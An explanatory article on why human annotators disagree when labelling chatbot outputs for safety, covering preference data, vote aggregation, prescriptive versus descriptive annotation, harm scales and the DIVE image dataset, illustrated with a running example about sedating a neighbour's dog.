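# Annotator perspective and disagreement in labelling data for AI safety

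## What safety labels are for and why annotators disagree

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgements to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them or a researcher can test the model against them. In AI safety, the examples are mostly text that a chatbot has written or might write, and the judgements concern harm, dignity or truthfulness. The people who make these judgements, called annotators or raters, are crowd workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, employees of data-labelling firms, and sometimes specialists. Language models increasingly do this work in place of people. The target value is the quality that the labels should record, and the safety policy is the set of written rules for deciding which outputs count as unsafe.

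Annotators often disagree about cases that matter. Some have misread the task, some are working from a badly worded rule, and some hold different views about what is harmful. A project that cannot distinguish these causes will tend to treat them all the same way, usually by taking a vote.

### One reply and its three uses

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a neighbour's dog barks all night, and asks what to put in the dog's food to make it sleep. The developer has the model write two replies. Reply A names a common antihistamine that makes dogs drowsy and adds that a vet should set the dose. Reply B declines to help sedate somebody else's pet and suggests talking to the owner. An annotator sees the question and both replies.

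The annotator's next step depends on the project. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, separates ratings, which score a single reply (say from 1 to 5), from rankings, which compare replies with each other. Most developers train on comparisons. The annotator often marks a degree of preference too. A five-point scale allows a tie, while the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, so annotators had to choose one reply. The degree of preference is mostly lost, because developers reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. An annotator who slightly preferred B and one who found A appalling leave the same record. The record also shows only that the annotator preferred the "chosen" reply to the other one, and both may have been bad.

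Thousands of such comparisons go into a reward model, a model that learns to score replies the way the annotators would. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, set out the standard recipe. Each reply gets a hidden score *r*, and the probability that an annotator prefers B to A depends only on the gap between the scores:

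$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The chatbot is then trained to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, still uses the same formula.

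That formula uses one *r* for everybody. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer reply B, the fitted gap is about 0.4, whether all 100 were nearly indifferent with a slight lean to B, or 60 were certain that B is right and 40 were certain that it is preachy. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, and that ignoring their differences can bias the scores and produce a chatbot that suits its intended public poorly. The score also combines many other influences. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which is a problem if the target value was truthfulness.

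A safety classifier is a model, usually small and fast, that screens what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Training it requires a different sort of label, in which the annotator marks a single reply safe or unsafe, perhaps with a category such as violence or fraud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier learns from thousands of such examples and has no access to the safety policy. It has to infer the rule from what the "unsafe" examples have in common. So if half the annotators thought that sedating a dog fell under the rule on animal cruelty and half did not, the classifier gets contradictory evidence about what the rule covers and has no text to check it against.

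OpenAI's newer safeguard models read the policy each time they judge a message, which makes the rules much easier to change. This reduces the need for labels but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. It also trained the internal predecessor of these models by rewarding agreement with human experts.

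The remaining use of safety labels is testing. Developers hold some labelled examples back from training, treat one label for each as correct (the gold label), and count how often a model matches it. In OpenAI's internal test, a model given several policies at once scores on an item only if it matches the "golden set" under all of them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces another benchmark, GuardZoo, which scores every model against gold labels from a stable core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators at a data firm. Over 80% of the team has at least a bachelor's degree.

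### How several labels become one

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose labels were used both to train a classifier and to make a test set. Twelve annotators produced 86,736 labels, an average of about 7,200 each, with at least three for every item. The team used majority vote to give each conversation a single safe-or-unsafe label, trained the classifier on most of the data, and kept 1,984 items for testing.

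Majority vote is easy to run and explain, and with three annotators and two options it always produces a winner. But it gives the same label for a 2–1 split as for a 3–0 one. If 40% of all the people who might have labelled reply A would call it unsafe, three of them drawn at random will return an "unsafe" majority about 35% of the time. The gold label for a contested reply therefore depends a good deal on which annotators labelled it, and a classifier that agrees with the outvoted annotator is marked wrong.

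AEGIS2.0 had a second problem because its annotators labelled whole conversations. If a user asked for something dangerous and the chatbot refused, the conversation could be labelled "unsafe" because of the question, and that label would also apply to the refusal. Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on the reply alone wherever the human vote was "unsafe". Training on the corrected labels substantially improved the classifier's judgement of replies. The annotators had done what the project asked, and more annotators per item would not have helped.

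### Three sources of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreement over safety labels into three causes. The dog can illustrate all three.

*Operational failure* means that an annotator misunderstood the task or made a mistake in doing it. For example, annotators are told to judge only the reply, but one is alarmed by the question and marks reply B unsafe even though it is a refusal. Oesterling and colleagues use this confusion between prompt and reply as their example, and note that many safety datasets make it more likely by attaching a single label to the pair. The remedy is better training and quality control, and perhaps a clearer annotation interface.

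*Policy ambiguity* means that the written rule allows more than one reading. The policy forbids "instructions for harming an animal". Reply A names a drug but no dose, and it is unclear whether that counts as an instruction or whether drowsiness counts as harm. Two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake, so more training in the same rule won't resolve the disagreement, and the rule has to be rewritten.

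*Value pluralism* means that annotators hold different views of what is harmful, demeaning or acceptable. The policy now defines a reply as unsafe if it helps the user do serious wrong to somebody else. Both annotators understand the policy and agree on the facts, but one thinks secretly medicating another household's dog is a serious wrong, while the other thinks it is a small trespass after a month without sleep. Better wording in the policy will not show which of them is right. The people running the project have to deliberate about whose view the label should record, or whether it should record both.

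Applying the wrong remedy does damage. Retraining the annotators in the last case teaches them to hide what they think. When annotators have misread the instructions, keeping every label out of respect for diversity treats their mistakes as opinions. Oesterling and colleagues' main objection to majority vote is that it treats all three cases the same way, leaving an ambiguous rule ambiguous and possibly silencing a minority.

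Oesterling and colleagues concede that the line between ambiguity and pluralism often blurs, because clarifying a rule usually means making a moral choice. Their example is a policy that requires outputs to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who spells out what that means in practice has to favour one understanding of equality over others. Similarly, in the dog example, adding a sentence to the policy saying that sedation is not harm would raise agreement, but it would also settle a dispute about how people may treat animals, possibly without anyone noticing the dispute.

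### What an agreement figure means

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with a coefficient of inter-rater reliability, because the simple percentage of matching labels can mislead. Two annotators who ignore the text and each mark nine replies in ten "safe" at random will still agree 82% of the time. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe the usual measure as roughly the probability that two people agree, adjusted for chance. A value of 1 means that the annotators agreed on every item, and 0 means that they agreed only as often as chance would produce, so the two random annotators would score about 0. A negative value means that they agreed less often than chance. A slightly negative value may be an accident of a small sample, but a clearly negative one suggests that the annotators are disagreeing systematically, for instance because one of them has reversed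 the scale. AEGIS2.0 reports agreement of about 74%; if that is the plain percentage of matching labels, readers need to know how common "unsafe" labels were to interpret it.

Even a coefficient of 1 shows only that the annotators agree. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get high agreement. The project succeeded, but it placed *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Financial pressure can also produce agreement. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, cite research in which annotators often report that clients disapprove of subjective answers and that departing from the instructions leads to rejected payments. Annotators in that position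 have a strong reason to guess what the client wants.

### From noise to human label variation

Researchers long treated disagreement as noise, which Kraus and Kroll define as unwanted variation that obscures the true label of an item. This view assumes that each item has a true label to recover. Some researchers merged the labels, by majority vote or by statistical methods that go back to the 1970s, and others threw out the items on which people disagreed. This is sensible for a task like counting how often a name occurs in a document.

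Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption of a single truth with an approach they called CrowdTruth. They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence from a medical text expressed between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes". Many people labelled each sentence (about 15 was the minimum for stable results), and the full spread of votes was kept instead of only the winning answer. A sentence that plainly called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus produced no disagreement. Another mentioned a wartime shortage of antibiotics and the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus. It split the workers because it only hints at a relation, so their disagreement was information about the sentence.

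In CrowdTruth, Aroyo and Welty marked workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker, an early attempt to separate operational failure from other causes of disagreement. They were also scornful of ever more detailed guidelines, which in their experience removed disagreement without improving the data, because annotators ended up making choices they did not believe in. This seems to conflict with the advice to resolve ambiguity by rewriting the policy. But a company can decide what its chatbot may say about sedating dogs, and an annotator can apply that rule without agreeing with it, while nobody can decide by decree what a medical sentence expresses.

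The current term, human label variation, comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). It means plausible variation between annotators' labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that the views cannot all be correct, when sometimes several are. In the terms used above, human label variation includes policy ambiguity and value pluralism but excludes operational failure. It also includes cases where the rule is clear but the item is not. Plank acknowledges that telling errors from real variation remains a hard and largely overlooked problem. This is the weak point of keeping all the labels, because the mistakes stay in the data too.

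The argument has changed what researchers write more than what most of them do. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and say that treating disagreement as noise is still the prevailing practice. Their review is polemical, but counts from a neighbouring field are consistent with it. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. Most merge their annotators' labels into one. Forty-eight use a simple majority rule, 27 bring in annotators from outside the original group, and only eight hold meetings to discuss disputed items. Nine discard items on which annotators disagreed, which makes the dataset cleaner but also easier to label than real-world content.

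These are public datasets, mostly of social media posts, and commercial work on chatbots may be better or worse. Hardly anyone outside the companies can check. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. Published data can also be incomplete. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 78 give no demographic information about the annotators, so nobody can use them to find out whether the annotators who were outvoted had anything in common.

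## Deciding whose standard the label records

The people running a labelling project must first decide whether annotators should apply a written standard or report their own judgement. "Is this reply unsafe?" can mean "does it break our rules?" or "do you think it does harm?" If the instructions don't specify which, some annotators will answer one question and some the other, and nobody can tell afterwards which question each label answers. Demographic records help to explain who gets outvoted only if all the annotators were answering the same question.

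*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named the two options. In *prescriptive annotation*, the project writes down one standard and every annotator must apply it, even if they disagree with it. In *descriptive annotation*, annotators report their own judgement, and the differences between them are part of the result. The better choice depends on what the labels are for. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels because it wants a model that behaves in one specified way, while a researcher studying how people differ about hate speech needs descriptive ones.

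Prescriptive annotation is expensive because it requires guidelines that cover the cases annotators will meet. Facebook's moderators were working from 300 pages of them in 2021. Whoever chooses the belief that goes into the guidelines may also overlook people who had no part in the choice, but outsiders can read the standard and object to it. Descriptive annotation needs little guidance, but it is expensive because, as in an opinion survey, the project has to decide whose opinions it wants and then find dozens or hundreds of those people for each item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study of toxic language that used 641 annotators for 15 texts. Mistakes are also harder to catch, because there is no right answer to check a label against.

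### One vote under two instruction sheets

Take reply A again, which names an antihistamine to quieten the neighbour's dog and leaves the dose to a vet. A prescriptive instruction sheet might read:

> Judge the reply, not the question. Mark the reply unsafe if it names a substance that the user could give to somebody else's animal to change its behaviour, even if the reply also advises asking a vet. Apply this rule even if you disagree with it. If you cannot tell whether the rule covers the reply, choose "not covered" and explain why in one sentence.

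A descriptive sheet might read:

> Do you personally think it is harmful for a chatbot to give this reply? There is no correct answer. Please don't guess what other people or the company would say.

Suppose 20 annotators work from each sheet, and each time 8 object to the reply and 12 do not. Reply A is unsafe under the prescriptive sheet because it names a substance, and the sentence about vets rules out the obvious exception. The 12 annotators who did not object are therefore wrong, an error rate of 60%, and a majority vote would produce a gold label that contradicts the policy. Voting corrects mistakes only when most annotators apply the rule correctly. Somebody should ask the 12 why they did not object. They need training if they skipped the sentence about vets, but the sheet needs rewriting if they thought the rule covered only replies that suggest dosing the dog in secret.

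Under the descriptive sheet, the same vote contains no errors, apart from any slips or misreadings. It is an estimate that 40% of the people these annotators represent find the reply harmful. The estimate is imprecise, since even with a random sample of 20 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. Telling the minority to reread the instructions would make no sense, and taking a majority vote would discard the finding.

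The agreement coefficient also means different things in prescriptive and descriptive projects. In a prescriptive project, a low value suggests a problem with the annotators or the guidelines. In a descriptive one, Röttger and colleagues argue, it measures at best how subjective the task is, and can't be used to judge the quality of the annotators or the dataset. Disagreeing with the rest is not a good reason to drop a descriptive annotator, because the task asks for each annotator's own view.

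Prescriptive projects often fail to use disagreement to improve their rules. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had five language models apply written safety rules and kept an item only if at least four of them agreed. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but the discarded items were the best evidence of where the rules needed work.

### What goes wrong when a project mixes them

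Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset projects never chose between surveying annotators' opinions and applying one rule consistently, so their labels do neither well. They placed eleven datasets of abusive language on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive and found two that fitted neither end. One of these had eleven detailed criteria for hate speech, which looks prescriptive, but a criterion such as "uses a problematic hashtag" leaves each annotator to decide what is problematic.

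Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, applied the distinction to the data that developers use to train chatbots. They noted that Ziegler and colleagues, who trained models to summarise text, took both views within a page, first calling the evaluation of a summary subjective and then discussing averaging more labels to cope with the "noise". If the evaluation is subjective, much of the variation that averaging removes is real disagreement between annotators.

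The large developers have also mixed the designs. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of its early data collection, in which crowd workers largely used their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Those instructions are descriptive, but a standard reward model does not account for differences between annotators. OpenAI made agreement with its own researchers one of four criteria for choosing labellers. This is closer to prescriptive annotation, except that part of the standard is the researchers' unwritten judgement, which outsiders cannot inspect.

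A less obvious mistake is to collect answers to one question and use them for another. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. For each of 2,000 images or texts per code, 20 people ticked which features were present, and the researchers counted any tick as a violation. Another 20 people saw the code itself and judged whether the item broke it. The ticks produced more violations, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Models trained on the ticks wrongly flagged more items, and they lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to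 40% of the training labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to a verdict. (They call the ticked features "descriptive" labels, but Röttger and colleagues use the word differently.) In a safety project, then, turning a policy into a checklist and computing the label will probably produce a stricter classifier than asking annotators whether the reply breaks the policy. The policy's owner might prefer the stricter classifier, but should know that the question format made it stricter.

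### Whether better definitions bring agreement

People usually respond to low agreement by writing a better definition. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested a simple version of this. They collected German tweets about the refugee crisis and asked 56 people about 20 of them. Twenty-five randomly chosen participants saw Twitter's short definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 used their own idea of hate speech. Everyone also said whether Twitter should ban each tweet and how offensive it was.

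The definition did not consistently improve reliability. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, while Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. Inexperience was not the whole problem, because the researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had reached only 0.38 when they labelled their own collection. Twenty tweets is a small sample, and borderline cases were probably common because the researchers had searched for hashtags that invite abuse, but a definition of a sentence or two was clearly not enough to make the labels reliable.

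Röttger and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, using 200 tweets on which earlier annotators had split two to one. They randomly divided 60 British crowd workers into three groups of 20. The first group gave their personal opinion and reached a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected coefficient) of 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third was given a two-part definition, under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, and reached 0.15. Members of the third group also tended to disagree with each other about the same tweets as members of the first. Annotators given a short definition seem to fall back on their own views, though they presumably believe they are applying the definition.

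So detailed guidelines can produce agreement even on posts that had divided people before. But length alone doesn't guarantee it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that three language models judging replies against OpenAI's long Model Spec reached a kappa of just 0.42.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, trained annotators with practice rounds as well as guidelines. The dataset is a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators for each language or country marked every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. They received extensive guidelines and were explicitly told to stick to them. Before starting, each annotator labelled 100 posts from older hate speech datasets, and the team repeated this exercise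 until agreement between annotators reached an alpha of 0.7. Each annotator then labelled 20,000 tweets, and a majority vote decided each tweet's label.

All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. But hateful tweets made up only 0.7% of the sample, or about 1,700, and the annotators split two to one on more than 15,000 tweets, so every hateful label could rest on a split vote without changing the 93.4%. The 0.7 agreement on the practice posts is better evidence for the method, because those posts came from datasets built to contain hate speech. However, Tonneau and colleagues kept practising until they reached the threshold, so the 0.7 reflects where they stopped and can't show how much of the agreement came from the guidelines.

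### What training to a threshold removes

Repeating a pilot until alpha reaches 0.7 shows that the annotators have converged, but not which standard they have adopted. In a team of three, two people who share a reading of the guidelines can persuade the third to accept it, and alpha will look the same as if all three had mastered the guidelines. An answer key written beforehand by whoever owns the policy would distinguish these cases, because annotators who agree with each other but not with the key have trained one another. The practice posts should also be new in every round, since people who relabel the same hundred can agree from memory.

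Training annotators to match a key removes errors, but it may also remove a view from the record. In prescriptive annotation this is intended, since annotators' disagreements with the standard aren't supposed to affect the labels. But the choice of standard can greatly change the labels. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues count abuse of political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, and it makes up as much as 66% of the hate in their German sample. Twitter's definition, as quoted by Ross and colleagues, lists race, religion, gender, disability and several other characteristics, but not politics. A German team could presumably train annotators to an agreement of 0.7 under either definition. The two sets of labels would then disagree about most of the German content labelled hateful in HateDay, and the agreement figures wouldn't show it.

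Training may also change the opinions annotators state. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, people who saw Twitter's definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for people who did not see it. Those who saw it also gave the same answer to "is it hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases. They may have answered the second question by applying Twitter's own rule, without changing their minds. Either way, anyone who wants to know what annotators think should ask them before showing them the guidelines.

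A project can check with fairly little work whether annotators disagree because of their own opinions or because of how they read the rule. Annotators give their personal judgement on a few hundred items, go through the training, and then label the same items by the rule. Where their opinions differed but their rule-based labels match the answer key, some annotators have set their own view aside to follow the rule, and the first round of labels shows how many held it. Where the rule-based labels still differ, the rule is probably unclear or somebody has misunderstood it. Whether to train a model on the recorded opinions is a separate dispute.

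### The room that rules leave

No guidelines settle every case. Buyl and colleagues call the latitude that remains *discretion*, and offer a way to measure it. For each pair of replies, they ask which reply each principle favours, taking the principles one at a time. The principles are in *consensus* if at least one favours a reply and none favours the other. They are in *conflict* if they favour different replies: "be helpful" favours reply A about the dog, and "reject cruelty" favours reply B. If no principle favours either reply, Buyl and colleagues speak of *indifference*. Annotators need discretion in cases of conflict and indifference. In a case of consensus they should have none, so Buyl and colleagues define "discretion arbitrariness" as

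$$DA = P(\text{annotator opposes the consensus} \mid \text{consensus exists and the annotator has a preference})$$

An annotator who flipped a coin would score 50%.

They applied this to two public datasets of human preferences, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, using 21 principles from Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs. Where the principles agreed, the human labels went against them in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the Peking data. Where they conflicted, Anthropic's annotators most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often favoured helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though they didn't favour any principle every time.

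"Arbitrariness" is too strong a word for the 28.9%. Anthropic's annotators were largely following their own intuitions, not these 21 principles. GPT-4o, a language model, judged which reply each principle favours, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious limitation. The figure therefore measures disagreement between one crowd's intuitions and one model's reading of a list that someone else wrote. Calling this arbitrariness treats descriptive labels as failed prescriptive ones. The figure would be an error rate if the annotators had worked from the list and the people who wrote it had judged which reply each principle favours.

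The finding about conflict also depends on GPT-4o's interpretations, but the underlying trade-off is general. Adding principles to cover more cases creates more conflicts, and narrowing the principles to reduce conflicts leaves more cases uncovered.

Courts have the same difficulty, and several researchers have borrowed from them. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares models to judges, who start from rules and earlier decisions and, in H. L. A. Hart's account, must balance competing interests when these don't settle a case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison. The researchers turned 56 principles from the published constitution of Anthropic's model Claude into separate rules and had five language models judge whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the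 models gave split verdicts in more than half of the conversations.

One remedy is to tell interpreters how to read the rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines textualism as following a statute's plain meaning and purposivism as following its original purpose. Under a rule against "instructions for harming an animal", a textualist annotator would probably pass reply A, which gives no dose, while a purposivist might well fail it. When He and colleagues tested twelve such instructions on models, using the five most divisive rules, giving no instruction produced the most disagreement, or nearly the most, on all five. A human project could easily add a line about how to read the rules, though people may not respond as the models did.

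The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues had a model propose new wordings and kept those that reduced disagreement between twelve ways of reading the rule. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when every reading gives the same verdict and 1 when two verdicts split evenly. The rule that a reply "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty scored 0.265, and changing the wording to "must not promote or condone" lowered the score to 0.027. A strict reader could fail a pancake recipe under the first wording because it does nothing to oppose torture, but nobody would fail it under the second. However, a neutral description of torture could also break the first rule and satisfy the second. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, even though the new wording no longer requires a reply to oppose these practices,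 only not to approve of them. He and colleagues concede that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that the rule reflects what its author intended.

*Statutory AI* (2026) takes its principles from existing law instead of writing new ones. This settles whose standard the model should follow, but somebody still has to interpret the law. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that interpretation can't be eliminated and that annotators should therefore record why they let one principle override another, as a judge does in an opinion. Doing this for every label would be slow. The "not covered" option on the prescriptive sheet is a quicker version, because annotators give a reason only when they find that the rule doesn't cover a case. The policy's owner can then decide those cases and add them to the guidelines as worked examples, so that the next annotator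 who gets an item about a sedated dog can look up the precedent.

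## Labelling harm

"Is this reply harmful?" is an incomplete question, whether annotators answer it from a written rule or from their own judgement. Reply A, which names a sedating antihistamine for the neighbour's dog, might hurt the dog, its owner, or the user if the neighbour finds out, but it won't hurt the annotator who reads it. Instructions cause harm when somebody acts on them, so an annotator who labels them is predicting what will happen. A picture of a mutilated body can distress anyone who looks at it, so an annotator who labels it can partly report their own reaction. Whoever writes the question has to decide whether to ask for a prediction or a reaction, whose harm counts, and what exactly the annotator should look at.

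### The prompt, the reply or the exchange

In AEGIS2.0, refusals inherited the label "unsafe" from the questions they refused. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how often labels on prompts differ from labels on replies. They put about 6,000 prompts to seven language models and had another model, Gemini, label whether each of the 41,944 replies complied with a malicious intent. The prompts' original labels matched the reply labels in 50.46% of cases, barely better than chance (kappa 0.06). About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were labelled harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

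Part of this gap comes from mixed definitions. Some source datasets labelled harmful requests as malicious, while others applied that label to attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not endanger anybody. The gap isn't an artefact of using a model as judge, because two people who labelled 1,050 of the replies matched the prompt labels only 57 to 61% of the time. The two agreed with each other on 92.57% of the replies, yet one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. As in HateDay, most items were harmless, so agreement was high despite a large difference in strictness.

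Annotators need to read the prompt, but they should judge the reply. The same sympathetic wording can support somebody who has had a bad day and endanger somebody in a crisis. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the companion chatbot Replika and labelled each reply relative to the user's preceding message. A separate question can record whether the user asked for something harmful, so that a refusal of a dangerous request gets a "yes" for the request and a "no" for the reply.

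### Who gets hurt, how badly and how likely

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, break harm down further than any form for human annotators could. They label a prompt by what would follow if a chatbot complied, which suits a filter that must decide before there is a reply to look at. Language models list everyone whom a compliant reply might affect, the actions that could hurt or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. Every effect gets a likelihood (low, medium or high), an extent (minor, significant, substantial or major) and a note of whether it is immediate. A harmfulness score adds up the effects:

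$$H = \sum_{e} d_e \, a_e \, p_e \, s_e \, t_e$$

The sum covers every effect *e* of every action on every affected party. The weights *a*, *p*, *s* and *t* depend on the type of action and on the effect's likelihood, extent and immediacy. The factor *d* discounts effects that are delayed or beneficial, and benefits have a minus sign. For reply A, the dog's drowsiness would be likely but minor, an overdose unlikely but major, and the user's night of sleep a benefit.

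Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 prompts that already had harmful or benign labels. Unlikely effects got weights near zero, and every extent above "minor" counted the same, so the overdose would barely affect reply A's score. These weights may reflect how those 500 prompts were labelled, but a developer who worries about rare disasters should want different ones. An advantage of this method is that the developer can see and change the weights.

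People could not fill in such a form. The models listed more than 10 affected parties per prompt, with at least three actions for each party and three effects for each action, or some 90 effects at the low end. Even two scales may be more than annotators can keep apart: when three psychiatrists rated severity and likelihood of harm separately for Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, the two ratings correlated at 0.914. Some of that correlation is built in, since a harmless reply gets the best mark on both scales. A form can avoid this by asking about severity and likelihood only when the annotator sees some harm:

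> Read the question for context, but judge only the reply. Assume the user does what it suggests.
> 1. Who could this hurt? Tick all that apply: the user, another person, an animal, a group of people, nobody.
> 2. If you ticked anyone, how bad would the harm be? Choose passing discomfort, harm that heals, or lasting harm or death.
> 3. How likely is that harm? Choose unlikely, possible or likely.
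>
> If you can't tell, choose "unsure" and say whether you didn't understand the reply, lack the background knowledge, or have another reason.

When two annotators disagree about reply A, their answers on this form are more useful than a "safe" label from one and an "unsafe" label from the other. For example, one may have forgotten the dog, while the other thought of it but considered drowsiness trivial.

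### Yes or no, a scale, or "unsure"

A yes/no question produces labels that a filter can use directly, but it makes every annotator choose a threshold for harm. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated replies on a graded harm scale. Their ratings usually differed by only one step, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", with almost no extreme mismatches. A yes/no question that put the line between those two steps would have turned these small differences into opposite labels. The study also counted default refusals separately from other "not at all harmful" replies. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would have looked the same as one that gives harmless help.

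Annotators use graded scales differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, note that some raters use only the ends of a scale and others cluster around a favourite score. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, the four annotators' median harm ratings for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99). Each item usually goes to a different handful of annotators, so its average score depends partly on how strict they are. Comparing each annotator's ratings with that annotator's own average reduces this problem, but it also removes any real difference in how much harm people see. Agreement about categories doesn't guarantee agreement about items. On yes/no labels for individual replies in *DisaBench*, kappa averaged only 0.31.

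Without an "unsure" option, an annotator who can't make sense of an item has to guess, and the guess looks like an opinion. The option is more useful if the annotator also gives a reason, because a garbled image needs to be removed, while an item from an unfamiliar culture needs a different annotator. Analysts often drop the "unsure" answers before computing averages. That is reasonable for garbled images, but when annotators lacked the cultural background, the average comes only from people who thought they had it.

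### How Google built DIVE

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a dataset built at Google that is the most detailed public attempt to put these choices into practice. It contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a text-to-image model generated from it. The design is descriptive because the instructions asked annotators to draw on their own values and experiences.

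The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that produce harmful images. Every pair already had six votes: an "unsafe" vote from the participant who submitted it and five votes from raters trained in a safety policy. Rastogi and colleagues sorted the pairs by type of violation (sexually explicit, violent or biased) and by topic, and took 50 pairs from each combination, or 100 for one broad category of violence. Within each combination they took the most divided pairs first, starting with those that had three "unsafe" votes out of six, then two, four, one, five and six.

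There were not enough divided pairs to go round:

| "Unsafe" votes out of six | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in Adversarial Nibbler | 1,768 | 447 | 219 | 196 | 281 | 2,308 |
| Pairs in DIVE | 366 | 228 | 165 | 134 | 52 | 55 |

Only 527 of the 1,000 pairs have between two and four "unsafe" votes. In another 366, only the submitter objected. DIVE therefore contains many pairs that trained raters had unanimously passed.

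Rastogi and colleagues recruited annotators in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They crossed two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities to make 30 groups of nearly equal size, and 637 annotators remained after quality checks. Each annotator rated about 50 pairs, which gave 31,980 responses in total. Each pair received about 32 responses, from between 20 and 30 of the groups. Each group therefore gave about one rating per pair, which is enough to estimate how young Black women rate images on average but not what they think of a particular image. Some group labels are also loose, such as "East Asian", which includes people whom Prolific lists as Middle Eastern.

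The annotator first saw only the prompt, and could reveal the image or skip it. The annotator then rated how harmful or offensive they found the image, and how harmful or offensive other people would find it, each on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". After that, the annotator ticked reasons and could add a comment. An annotator who answered "unsure" to a harm rating was asked why.

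### Harm to self and harm to others

Overall reliability in DIVE was 0.24, which would be alarming in a prescriptive project, but DIVE is descriptive. Rastogi and colleagues also looked for items on which people would differ, so 0.24 is not an estimate of the typical level of agreement about AI-generated images.

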